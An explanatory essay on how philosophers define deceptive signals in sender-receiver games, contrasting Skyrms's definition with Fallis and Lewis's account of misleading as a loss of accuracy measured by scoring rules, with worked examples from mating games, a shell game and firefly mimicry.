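# Measuring Deceptive Signals by the Receiver's Loss of Accuracy

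## Sender-receiver games and Skyrms's definition of deception

Signaling theory studies how agents influence one another's behaviour through signals such as alarm calls, courtship displays, warning colours and human speech. Biologists call some signals deceptive, whether they come from insects, birds or people. But an insect has no plan to fool anyone, and its victim may hold no beliefs, so it is unclear what "deceptive" means in such cases. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that mentions neither plans nor beliefs. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if it moves the receiver's probabilities in the wrong direction, and the sender benefits and the receiver is harmed as a result. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis kept the outline of this definition but rejected Skyrms's test for "wrong direction". They argue that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's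 probabilities less accurate overall, which formal epistemologists already measure with functions called scoring rules.

### Deception without intention or belief

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, start from the traditional philosophical analysis, on which one person deceives another if and only if the first intentionally causes the second to hold a false belief. Fireflies are a difficult case for this analysis. Females of the predatory genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of another genus, *Photinus*, much as a receptive *Photinus* female would, and try to eat the males that approach. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, followed hunting females of one *Photuris* species in a Mexican pine–oak forest. In 83 of 92 observations, a female exchanged signals with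 at least one male. Only 9 observations ended with a capture, and males often hovered within a metre of the female for several minutes without coming closer. Biologists call this deception without supposing that the female has any view about what the male thinks. It is also unclear whether a hovering male has a false belief or only some inclination that falls short of one.

A butterfly's wing pattern can mislead predators without any action or intention on the butterfly's part. Some females of the swallowtail *Papilio polytes*, which is harmless to eat, carry the wing pattern of the toxic *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, and a single gene controls whether they do. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* (Palmer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reports two trials with paper replicas in Singapore. The first showed no difference in attacks between the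 patterns. In the second, which used moving replicas with live mealworms for bodies, birds attacked 24 of 60 mimetic replicas and 34 of 60 nonmimetic ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the field experiment in *Pattern Matters in the Aposematic Colouration of Papilio polytes Butterflies*, predators attacked models with an altered pattern more often than faithful copies. This also supports the conclusion that the pattern protects the butterflies, though the protection may be modest.

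Belief is too strict a requirement even for people. A weather report can raise someone's confidence in rain without convincing her, and a big bet in poker can drive out an opponent who only suspects a strong hand. Skyrms therefore replaces belief with the probabilities of the possible states of the world from the receiver's standpoint. For someone who has seen the true state, every probability is already zero or one. These probabilities need not be anybody's degrees of belief, because Skyrms wants his theory to cover bacteria, which also send and receive signals.

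Intention did have a job in the old analysis, as Fallis and Lewis point out: it separated deceivers from those who mislead by mistake. In Skyrms's version the sender's benefit does that job. If a misleading signal pays, something reinforces the practice of sending it, and its persistence is no accident. His standard model of such reinforcement is the replicator dynamics, which Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of the 2010 book, writes as

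dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U]

where p(A) is the share of the population that follows strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff in the population. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, through offspring or through imitation, and nobody has to understand why. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the word "reward" the same mechanical reading: behaviour that earns more of it happens more often. The benefit can also go to the sender's relatives, and so to her genes, at some cost to herself. Biologists had drawn the line in a similar place. In Oxford University Press's *Principles of Communication*, a textbook chapter, signaling is honest when both parties gain fitness and deceitful when the receiver pays a cost.

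### States, signals and acts

Skyrms states his definition for sender-receiver games, which David Lewis (not the Lewis of Fallis and Lewis) introduced in 1969. Nature picks one of several mutually exclusive states of the world at random. The sender observes which state is true and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of a wife who tells her husband by phone whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both are better off if he brings an umbrella exactly when he needs one. David Lewis considered only games of this kind, in which the players' interests coincide. Skyrms also studied games in which the payoffs diverge, as they do for a *Photuris* female and the male she may eat. In these games, a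 sender can gain from the receiver's error.

Signals in these games have no built-in meaning. Swap two signals in the sender's rule and in the receiver's rule alike, and every payoff stays the same. What a signal indicates depends on the sender's whole strategy, meaning her rule for which signal to send in each state, possibly with an element of chance. If she sends signal M equally often in every state, M carries no information about the state. If she sends it more often in some states than in others, its arrival shifts the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let P(S) be the prior probability of state S, the one that holds before any signal arrives, and let P(M | S) be the probability that the sender sends M when S is true. The posterior, the probability of S once M has arrived, is

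P(S | M) = P(S) × P(M | S) / [the sum of P(S′) × P(M | S′) over all states S′]

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, notes that Skyrms means only this when he writes of signals "changing" probabilities. A signal can change probabilities in this sense without a firefly calculating them.

A receiver is calibrated if his posterior matches how often the sender actually sends the signal in each state. The receivers in Fallis and Lewis's examples are calibrated, and they choose the act with the highest expected payoff given the posterior. Evolution or learning could produce such receivers. The assumption also means that the deception can't be blamed on the receiver being ill-informed or irrational. For example, a poker player may know exactly how often her opponent bluffs and still misjudge a particular hand.

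The sender's rule and the receiver's rule together form a signaling system. David Lewis reserved that term for equilibria, pairs of rules in which neither player could do better by changing their own rule alone. Fallis and Lewis drop this restriction because deception can also occur before a population reaches an equilibrium.

### Game 1 and two ways of playing it

One game from Skyrms's book recurs throughout the dispute. Fallis and Lewis call it Game 1 and illustrate it with a story about a simple animal species. The senders are females of three types: terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. The receivers are males, who choose where to mate. In each cell below, the female's payoff comes first and the male's second.

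| State | A1: dry land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An aquatic female can mate only in the water, where both she and the male get their highest payoff. With the other two types, the male and female prefer different places. She does much better on the beach, while he does slightly better on dry land if she is terrestrial and in the water if she is amphibious. The three types are equally common, so the prior is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and sending a signal doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. A male who gets no signal should choose the water, where his expected payoff is 6.7, compared with 5.3 on the beach and 3.3 on land.

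In System 1.1, terrestrial and amphibious females all send the signal M1 and aquatic females send M2. It is as if the first two types announced "I am either terrestrial or amphibious" and left it at that. In System 1.2, aquatic females have a signal of their own, M3, and the other two types mix. A terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9; an amphibious female sends M2 with probability 7/9 and M1 with probability 2/9. Each female might randomize in this way, or 7/9 of the females of a type might always send one signal and the remaining 2/9 the other. The male faces the same odds either way. When he receives M1 in System 1.2, the probability that the female is terrestrial becomes

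P(S1 | M1) = (1/3 × 7/9) / (1/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 2/9 + 1/3 × 0) = 7/9

The same calculation yields the other posteriors.

| System | Signal | Probability of sending it in S1, S2, S3 | Posterior for S1, S2, S3 | Male's best act and expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | M1 | 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | beach, 8 |
| 1.1 | M2 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | water, 10 |
| 1.2 | M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | beach, 8 |
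| 1.2 | M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | (2/9, 7/9, 0) | beach, 8 |
| 1.2 | M3 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | water, 10 |

The exact fractions matter because after M1 in System 1.2, the male expects 7/9 × 10, or about 7.8, on dry land, just less than the 8 he expects on the beach. If a female who sent M1 had a more than 4/5 chance of being terrestrial, he would take her to dry land instead. With these fractions, females of every type get 10, their highest possible payoff, and both systems are equilibria. If females always revealed their type, they would average only 4.7.

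### The definition and its two clauses

Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Deception is misinformation that the sender sends systematically and that benefits her at the receiver's expense.

Skyrms's definition does not say what benefit and expense are measured against. According to Fallis and Lewis, in practice Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would get if the receiver knew the true state for certain. For example, a male who knew that a female was amphibious would choose the water, giving her 2 and him 10. When she sends M1, in either system, he goes to the beach instead, and she gets 10 while he gets 8. She gains and he loses relative to full knowledge, so this part of the definition is met. However, the male still does better on average by heeding the signals of System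 1.1 than by ignoring them, earning 8.7 rather than 6.7 across the three types.

Fallis and Lewis object to this part of the definition too. They describe a two-state game in which a misleading signal satisfies Skyrms's condition because it earns the sender 4, where full disclosure would have earned her 0. But another available signal, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, would earn her 12, and under the replicator dynamics the misleading signal becomes rarer over time. Sending it may therefore be a mistake, which the benefit condition was supposed to exclude. They would also drop the requirement that the receiver lose by the signal, because people tell white lies for the hearer's good and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. Skyrms thought that this requirement mattered little.

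Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The first condition implies the second. If the true state has prior probability p and posterior probability q, the total probability of the false states changes from 1 − p to 1 − q, because probabilities sum to one. When q is lower than p, that total rises, so at least one false state must have become more probable. The first condition is therefore redundant, and a signal is misinformation exactly when it makes some false state more probable.

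With two states, a signal raises the probability of the false state whenever it lowers the probability of the true one, and vice versa, so the two clauses pick out the same signals. With three or more states, the clauses can pick out different signals, because a signal can raise the probability of one false state by lowering that of another while the probability of the true state stays the same or also rises. Godfrey-Smith observes that many signals then carry accurate information and misinformation at once.

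Skyrms's measure of a signal's informational content shows the difference. It lists, for each state, the base-2 logarithm of the posterior probability divided by the prior. A positive entry means that the signal has made the state more probable, and a negative entry means less probable. For M1 the list is (1.22, −0.58, −∞) in System 1.2 and (0.58, 0.58, −∞) in System 1.1. Suppose that the sender is amphibious, so that the second entry belongs to the true state. In System 1.2 that entry is negative and the entry for the false state S1 is positive, so M1 is misinformation by both clauses. In System 1.1 M1 raises the probabilities of the true state and S1 equally and reduces the probability of S3 to zero, so it is misinformation by the second clause alone. Skyrms's definition makes M1 deceptive in both systems. Fallis and Lewis accept that verdict for System 1.2 but reject it for System 1.1.

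## Signals that make a false state more probable without misleading

Fallis and Lewis use a shell game as their main counterexample to Skyrms's test for misinformation. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets an onlooker turn over any one of them. Each cup is equally likely to hide the ball, so her probabilities start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If she turns over the third cup and finds the ball, her probabilities become (0, 0, 1). If that cup is empty, they become (1/2, 1/2, 0).

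Suppose she sees that the third cup is empty, and the ball is under the second. Her probability for the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does her probability for a false one, that the ball is under the first cup. By Skyrms's test, the second increase alone makes what she saw misinformation. But the third cup really is empty, and she now knows one place where the ball isn't. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she has made progress, wherever the ball is.

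Skyrms's test also has the odd result that an onlooker who accepted it could tell at once that she had been misinformed, but could do nothing about it. Whether the ball is under the first cup or the second, seeing that the third is empty has raised the probability of a false state, so the test counts it as misinformation. Yet going back to 1/3 for each cup would mean treating a cup she has seen to be empty as a possible hiding place.

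The signal M1 in System 1.1 changes the male's probabilities in the same way, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the onlooker has not been misled, the male has not been misled either, even when the female is amphibious and the signal has raised the probability that she is terrestrial. Skyrms himself holds that a deceptive signal must mislead, so M1 is not deceptive, however much the female gains by it.

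The female has a stake in what the male learns, whereas the onlooker picked the cup herself. This difference doesn't affect the calculation, because the only fact about the sender that Bayes' rule uses is how often the sender sends the signal in each state. If the performer, for selfish reasons, always lifted the third cup when it was empty, a calibrated onlooker would still end up at (1/2, 1/2, 0).

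### Ruling out one state of many

The same thing happens in any game with three or more states. Let the prior probabilities be p1, p2, …, pn, and suppose that a sender never sends M in state k but sends it equally often in all the other states. Bayes' rule then gives, for each state i that remains,

P(Si | M) = pi / (1 − pk)

Because the probabilities must still sum to one, ruling out state k multiplies the probability of each remaining state, including the true one, by 1/(1 − pk), which is 3/2 in the shell game. With two states, only the true one remains, and its probability becomes 1. With three or more, at least one false state also remains, so its probability rises too.

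It matters that the sender sends M equally often in the remaining states, because Fallis and Lewis's claim that eliminating a false state necessarily raises the probability of all the others is true only if the others keep their ratios. In System 1.2, M1 also rules out S3, yet it lowers the probability of S2 from 1/3 to 2/9, because terrestrial females send it far more often than amphibious ones. A signal can therefore rule out a false state and still mislead. The counterexample to Skyrms is the case in which a false state is eliminated and the remaining states keep their ratios.

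The verdict is harder to accept with more cups. Suppose there are 100 cups and the onlooker turns over 99 empty ones. The first raises the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup from 1/100 to 1/99, so by Skyrms's test it is misinformation. So are the next 97. The last empty cup is not, because it leaves no false state whose probability could rise. The onlooker now knows where the ball is, but the test counts 98 of the 99 observations she used to find it as misinformation.

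According to Fallis and Lewis, (1/2, 1/2, 0) is more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when S2 is true on every measure of inaccuracy that formal epistemologists have proposed. But on one of these measures, the Brier rule, ruling out a false state does not always increase accuracy when the priors are unequal.

The objection is older than Fallis and Lewis's joint paper. Skyrms had called M1 in System 1.1 a "half-truth", because it raises the probability of S2 when S1 is true and of S1 when S2 is true. Godfrey-Smith replied in his review that, put into words, M1 means "S1 or S2", which is true whenever a female sends it. She knows more than that but keeps it to herself. As he puts it, "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, agree, and call this strategic withholding of information. They point out that the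 beach suits the male reasonably well with either type of female who sends M1, so he never chooses an act that is good only in a state that doesn't hold.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that combine

Fallis and Lewis's other argument eliminates no state, so it doesn't depend on anyone becoming certain of anything. S1 is the true state throughout, which means the ball is under the first cup. The onlooker now listens to bystanders instead of turning a cup over. One of them says that the ball isn't under the third cup. He is not very reliable, but he is twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. Her probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A second bystander, independent of the first and just as reliable, then says that the ball isn't under the second cup, which moves her probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

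| What she learns | Before | After | False states that become more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint against the third cup | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | S2 |
| That this hint was a pure guess | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | S3 |
| Hint against the second cup, after the hint against the third | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | S3 |
| Both hints together | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | none |

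By Skyrms's test, the hint against the third cup is misinformation because it makes the second cup more probable. If the bystander then admits that he was only guessing, her probabilities return to where they began. By the same test, this admission is also misinformation, because it makes the third cup more probable. Fallis and Lewis grant that there is no contradiction in a change and its exact reversal both taking her in the wrong direction, but they find it very strange.

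Both hints are true, and each is misinformation by Skyrms's test. But together they raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower that of each false state to 1/4, which is an improvement by any standard.

It is not unusual for two pieces of evidence to mislead separately but help together. Fallis and Lewis note that the later piece usually doesn't mislead someone who already has the earlier one. If Skyrms is right, it does in this case, because the hint against the second cup raises the probability of the third from 1/5 to 1/4 for an onlooker who has already heard the other hint. Each hint would then misinform her, even though together they improve her view.

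Skyrms could reply that his definition concerns a signal that moves the probability of *a* state in the wrong direction, so perhaps he never meant to judge the receiver's probabilities as a whole. The hint against the third cup moves the onlooker's probability for S2 in the wrong direction and those for S1 and S3 in the right direction. Its reversal does the opposite. On this reading the results are no longer strange, but "misinformation" means only that some false state has become more probable, which is true of many signals that nobody would connect with deception.

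Shea and colleagues describe one such case from Skyrms's own book. The sender and receiver have the same payoffs, so their interests do not conflict, but they have only two signals for three equally probable states.

| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The best they can do is for the sender to use M1 for both S1 and S2 and M2 for S3. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3, and their average payoff is 7. When S2 is true, M1 raises the probability of S1 from 1/3 to 1/2, the same shift as in the shell game, so M1 is misinformation. Skyrms avoids calling it deception only because of the benefit condition, which fails here because the sender gets 4 and would have got 6 if the receiver had known the state. His test for misinformation doesn't distinguish a sender who has too few signals from one who is trying to deceive.

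### The example against Kant

Skyrms used his definition to argue against Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that a maxim of lying whenever it is advantageous would defeat itself if everybody adopted it. Other philosophers had already replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms made the stronger claim that universal deception can be an equilibrium, which evolution or learning could maintain.

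Skyrms's counterexample to Kant, as Fallis and Lewis describe it, is a modified version of Game 1 in which every signal rules out a false state and so makes another false state more probable. System 1.1 as it stands is not an example of this, because an aquatic female's signal reveals her type.

Suppose a game has four equally common types of female, grouped in two pairs, and payoffs that depend on where the male goes. Each pair has its own beach, where the female gets 10 and the male gets 8. Each type also has her own place, where she gets 2 and he gets 10. Anywhere else, both get nothing. Females in one pair all send M1, females in the other all send M2, and the male goes to the beach of the pair that sends the signal he receives. Neither side can do better by changing its rule alone. Whatever the female's type, her signal raises the probability of a false state, that she is the other type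 in her pair, from 1/4 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Every signal in this population is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

But each signal also raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2 and eliminates two false ones. A male who ignored the signals could do no better than always choosing the same beach, which would earn him 4 on average, while a male who follows them earns an average of 8. The system lasts because males benefit from following the signals, so it is not evidence that receivers would keep responding to signals that usually led them away from the truth.

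Fallis (2015) made the central point before the joint paper, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*. The supposedly deceptive signals in Skyrms's games merely fail to make the receiver as well off epistemically as she could have been. She isn't misled, so Kant would not have regarded the games as examples of deception. Fallis and Lewis extend the criticism to an example of deception that the philosopher Justin Bruner proposed in 2015. The philosopher Cédric Paternotte was milder in his review of Skyrms's book. He thought the model interesting but less damaging to Kant than it looks, since half-truths are not completely deceptive and Skyrms's definition leaves out intention. His point about intention would stand even if the signals did mislead, because Kant was writing about a maxim that a person adopts, and fireflies don't adopt maxims.

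System 1.2 is an equilibrium and contains misleading signals, so deception at equilibrium is also possible on Fallis and Lewis's view. But the deception is not universal. An amphibious female misleads the male in the 2/9 of cases in which she sends M1. In the other 7/9 she sends M2, which raises the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 7/9 and lowers the probabilities of the other two types. No other choice of fractions could make the deception universal, because on the standard measures of accuracy no signal can mislead a calibrated receiver in every state in which the sender uses it.

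### Half-truths and withheld information

The best defence of Skyrms is based on what the male does. Suppose that the female is amphibious. With no signal, he would go to the water, which is his best choice on the prior, and get 10. After M1, he goes to the beach and gets 8. Her signal has drawn him away from the act that was best for him and made her 8 points better off. It seems natural to call that deception, even if what she "told" him was true.

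Human half-truths seem to support this. The handbook chapter *lying and omissions* (2018) holds that deceptive omissions, including half-truths, can be just as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. It draws partly on philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. Listeners who expect this draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a job applicant says that he "studied at" a university, an employer may well infer that he graduated, because applicants who didn't graduate usually mention it.

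But the employer is misled because she has become more confident of something false at the expense of the truth. The male in System 1.1 is not misled in this way. He is calibrated, and his posterior already reflects that amphibious females never identify themselves. M1 does not change the relative probability of the two remaining types, so he draws no false conclusion from it. Fallis and Lewis accept that withholding information can mislead people, but deny that it always does.

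Shea and colleagues offer a contrasting case that they do regard as deception. A female wants to mate only with a high-quality male. A quarter of the males are high-quality, and they always send a costly signal. The rest are low-quality and send it a third of the time. A female who receives the signal should therefore raise the probability that the male is high-quality from 1/4 to 1/2, and at equilibrium she accepts half of the males who send it. If the male is low-quality, the probability of the true state has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2, and if she accepts him she gets 0 instead of the 1 she would get by refusing. Fallis and Lewis agree that this is deception, although they define the term differently. Neither side needs to count a signal as deceptive merely because it is incomplete.

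M1 still leaves the male 2 points worse off when the female is amphibious, but he would have done well without the signal only by luck. He would have gone to the water mainly because aquatic females might be there, and the same choice would have gained him nothing with a terrestrial female, where M1 gains him 8. Better information sometimes leads to a worse result. Suppose a gambler is about to bet on the second of three cups, sees that the third is empty, and bets on the first instead. If the ball is under the second, she loses because she saw the empty cup, but seeing it didn't mislead her about where the ball is.

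Comparing the two systems shows that the dispute is over what counts as deception. When an amphibious female sends M1, the male goes to the beach in both System 1.1 and System 1.2, and the payoffs are the same. If deception means getting the receiver to act in a way that suits the sender, the two signals are equally deceptive, and Fallis and Lewis are distinguishing between signals that have the same effect on the male's behaviour. If deception means moving his probabilities away from the truth, the signals differ, because the probability that she is amphibious rises to 1/2 in one system and falls to 2/9 in the other. Skyrms can't easily take the first view, since he defines misinformation by changes in the probabilities and treats the payoffs as a further condition.

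Skyrms could drop the requirement that a deceptive signal mislead. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that a person can deceive another just by keeping her from becoming epistemically better off. Fallis concedes that, in this sense, Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible. Fallis and Lewis reply that most philosophers, including Kant and Skyrms, take misleading to be necessary for deception, and that other writers already call the remaining cases "keeping someone in the dark." They apply this term even to the mating signals of predatory fireflies, which they admit seem deceptive. Their choice has the advantage of distinguishing signals that mislead from signals that only withhold information. For example, an amphibious female who sends M1 in System 1.1 leaves the male knowing less than he might, but closer to the truth than he was.

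## Misleading as loss of accuracy

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a misleading signal moves the receiver's probabilities away from the truth, but they think he measured the distance badly. Skyrms checks the states one at a time and counts a signal as misinformation if it makes even one false state more probable. Fallis and Lewis propose looking at the whole distribution, so that a signal is misleading if and only if the receiver's posterior is less accurate than his prior, given the true state.

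If the female in Game 1 is amphibious, the perfectly accurate distribution is (0, 1, 0). Her signal may move the male's probabilities closer to this distribution or further away. Given a function that measures the inaccuracy of a distribution, the accuracy loss is the inaccuracy of his posterior minus that of his prior. The signal misleads him when the loss is positive.

A signal can mislead when sent in one state and inform when sent in another. In System 1.2, M1 leaves the male with probabilities (7/9, 2/9, 0) whoever sends it. This greatly improves his accuracy if the female is terrestrial, but not if she is amphibious.

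This proposal removes the odd results about the bystanders' hints in the shell game. A change and its exact reversal have equal and opposite losses, so they can't both mislead. The losses from successive changes also add up to the loss from the whole sequence, so two misleading steps can't amount to an improvement. On the Brier rule, which is defined below, the onlooker's inaccuracy when the ball is under the first cup is 0.667 at the start. It falls to 0.56 after the hint against the third cup and to 0.375 after the hint against the second, so neither hint misleads her. If, before she hears the other hint, the first bystander admits that he was guessing, her inaccuracy returns to 0.667. His admission misleads her even though it is true, because it makes her give up a hint that happened to be right.

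### Scoring rules and strict propriety

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability distribution and a state, and gives the inaccuracy of the distribution if that state is true. Zero is a perfect score, and higher scores are worse. The name comes from economics, where, as Joyce explains in *Accuracy and Coherence*, an employer might dock a weather forecaster's pay according to how far her forecasts were from what happened. Joyce instead treats scoring rules as tools with which a third party can assess someone's probabilities, whether or not that person is trying to score well. This suits signaling theory, since a male in Game 1 is trying to mate and doesn't care about his score. The calculation needs only the probabilities and the true state, so the probabilities don't have to be anybody's degrees of belief.

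Not every function of this kind is a sensible measure of inaccuracy. Joyce requires, among other things, that a measure be truth-directed. If one distribution is at least as close to the truth as another on every state, and closer on at least one, the measure must give it the better score.

The other standard requirement is strict propriety. Let b = (b1, b2, …, bn) be a probability distribution over n states, and let I(b, i) be its inaccuracy when state i is true. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every b and every other distribution c,

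b1 × I(b, 1) + … + bn × I(b, n) < b1 × I(c, 1) + … + bn × I(c, n)

The left side is the expected inaccuracy of b and the right side is the expected inaccuracy of c, both calculated with the probabilities in b. Strict propriety therefore means that anyone with the probabilities b should expect b to be less inaccurate than any alternative.

The absolute distance between a forecast and the truth fails this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is 0.7, and her penalty is the distance between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she announces 0.7, but only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if she announces that rain is certain, so she can lower her expected penalty by claiming more confidence than she has. Squaring the distances removes this incentive, because her expected penalty is then 0.21 for announcing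 0.7 and 0.30 for announcing certainty.

Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, give the epistemic version of the point. If strict propriety failed, a person could lower her expected inaccuracy by changing her probabilities without any new evidence, so telling her to be accurate would make her opinions unstable. They also mention Blackwell and Drucker's objection that someone who realises she once misread her evidence ought to change her probabilities without new evidence, which strict propriety seems to forbid. A calibrated receiver has made no such mistake, so the objection doesn't affect the cases here.

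A calibrated receiver's posterior matches how often each state is true when he receives the signal. So if b is his posterior after M and c is his prior, the left side of the inequality is his average inaccuracy when M arrives, and the right side is what that average would have been if he had ignored M. Strict propriety therefore implies that any signal that changes a calibrated receiver's probabilities makes them more accurate on average, so no signal can mislead him in every state in which the sender uses it.

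M1 in System 1.2 is an example. Under the Brier rule, the male's inaccuracy after M1 is 0.099 if the female is terrestrial and 1.210 if she is amphibious. Seven out of nine females who send M1 are terrestrial, so his average inaccuracy is 0.346, about half of the 0.667 he would have had without a signal. The amphibious females can mislead him with M1 only because he usually learns something from it.

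### Three rules and two shifts

Lewis and Fallis give formulas for the three most frequently cited scoring rules, in the versions that apply to a set of mutually exclusive states. When state i is true, the inaccuracy of b is

Brier rule: (1 − bi)² + [the sum of bj² over all the false states j]

Logarithmic rule: −ln bi

Spherical rule: 1 − bi / √(b1² + b2² + … + bn²)

All three rules are strictly proper. The Brier rule, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the squared straight-line distance between the receiver's distribution and the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the true state. The spherical rule depends on the angle between these two distributions, treated as vectors. Both rules use the probabilities the receiver assigns to the false states as well as to the true one.

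The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state. If it is the right measure of accuracy, a signal misleads exactly when it makes the true state less probable. This is Skyrms's test for misinformation without the clause about false states. Fallis and Lewis remark that it would have made sense for Skyrms to adopt this version. He already measures the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory, which reduces to the logarithmic rule when one of the distributions gives the true state probability 1.

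Suppose again that the female is amphibious, so S2 is true. The male's probabilities start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and M1 changes them to (1/2, 1/2, 0) in System 1.1 and to (7/9, 2/9, 0) in System 1.2. Under the Brier rule, his inaccuracy after M1 in System 1.1 is (1 − 1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 0.5. The other entries below are calculated from the formulas in the same way.

| Male's probabilities for S1, S2, S3 | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
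|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), before any signal | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.423 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0), after M1 in System 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0), after M1 in System 1.2 | 1.210 | 1.504 | 0.725 |

Each column has its own scale. For probability distributions, the Brier rule runs from 0 to 2 and the spherical rule from 0 to 1, while the logarithmic rule has no upper limit. Values such as 1.210 and 0.725 therefore can't be compared across columns, but the direction of change within each column is meaningful. All the columns show that M1 makes the male's probabilities more accurate in System 1.1 and less accurate in System 1.2, so it misleads him about an amphibious female only in System 1.2.

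Agreement among three rules doesn't settle the matter, because there are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed conditions that only the Brier rule satisfies, and so did D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a weakness in each proposal. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, for example, assume that inaccuracy depends on straight-line distance, without giving a reason to prefer it to other kinds of distance. Other philosophers defend the logarithmic rule. Most work now assumes only that the measure is strictly proper.

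### An argument that needs no chosen rule

Fallis and Lewis therefore argue for their verdict on System 1.2 without choosing a rule. It isn't obvious that the male ends up worse off when an amphibious female sends M1. Two of the changes are bad: the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the probability of S1, which is false, rises from 1/3 to 7/9. But the probability of S3, which is also false, falls from 1/3 to 0, which is good. They compare both his prior and his posterior with a distribution he never has, (2/3, 1/3, 0), to show that the bad outweighs the good.

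We first compare the intermediate distribution with the receiver's posterior, (7/9, 2/9, 0). The intermediate distribution gives the true state a higher probability (1/3 instead of 2/9) and the false state S1 a lower one (2/3 instead of 7/9). Both give S3 probability 0. The posterior is therefore worse on two states and the same on the third. This assumes truth-directedness.

The intermediate distribution and the prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), both give the true state a probability of 1/3. They differ only in how they divide the other 2/3 between the false states. The prior divides it equally, while the intermediate distribution puts all of it on S1. Philosophers disagree about whether this falsity distribution affects accuracy. If it doesn't, the two are equally accurate, and if it does, Fallis and Lewis hold that the prior is more accurate because it avoids concentrating the probability of error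 on one false state. The prior is therefore at least as accurate as the intermediate distribution, assuming that concentrating probability on one false state never improves accuracy.

The posterior is therefore less accurate than the intermediate distribution, which is no more accurate than the prior. This makes the posterior less accurate than the prior, provided that "less accurate than" is transitive. Any scoring rule guarantees transitivity because it expresses inaccuracy as a number. The intermediate distribution has an inaccuracy of 0.889 on the Brier rule, 1.099 on the logarithmic rule and 0.553 on the spherical rule. Consistent with the argument, the logarithmic score equals the prior's, and the other two lie between the prior's and the posterior's.

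The argument works for any number of states that start out equally probable. Suppose there are n states and a signal pushes the probability of the true one below 1/n. We can construct an intermediate distribution by moving just enough probability from the false states to the true one to bring it back to 1/n. By truth-directedness, this distribution is more accurate than the posterior. The prior also gives the true state 1/n but spreads the rest evenly, so it is at least as accurate as the intermediate distribution. The prior is therefore more accurate than the posterior, which means the signal is misleading.

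All the signaling systems Fallis and Lewis discuss start from an even prior, so this covers them. With an uneven prior, the comparison between falsity distributions may reverse, and they acknowledge that a fall in the probability of the true state may not always be misleading.

Of the three assumptions, the one about falsity distributions is the easiest to doubt, because it treats all false states as equally far from the truth. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, a reply to another of Fallis and Lewis's arguments, objects that some false hypotheses may be closer to the truth than others. For instance, a terrestrial female can mate on the beach, as an amphibious one can, but an aquatic female can't. If "terrestrial" is the smaller error, moving probability from S3 to S1 might improve the male's distribution, perhaps by enough to outweigh the fall in the probability of S2. On a measure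 that treats some errors as smaller than others, the argument doesn't show that M1 misleads.

### When misleading is no accident

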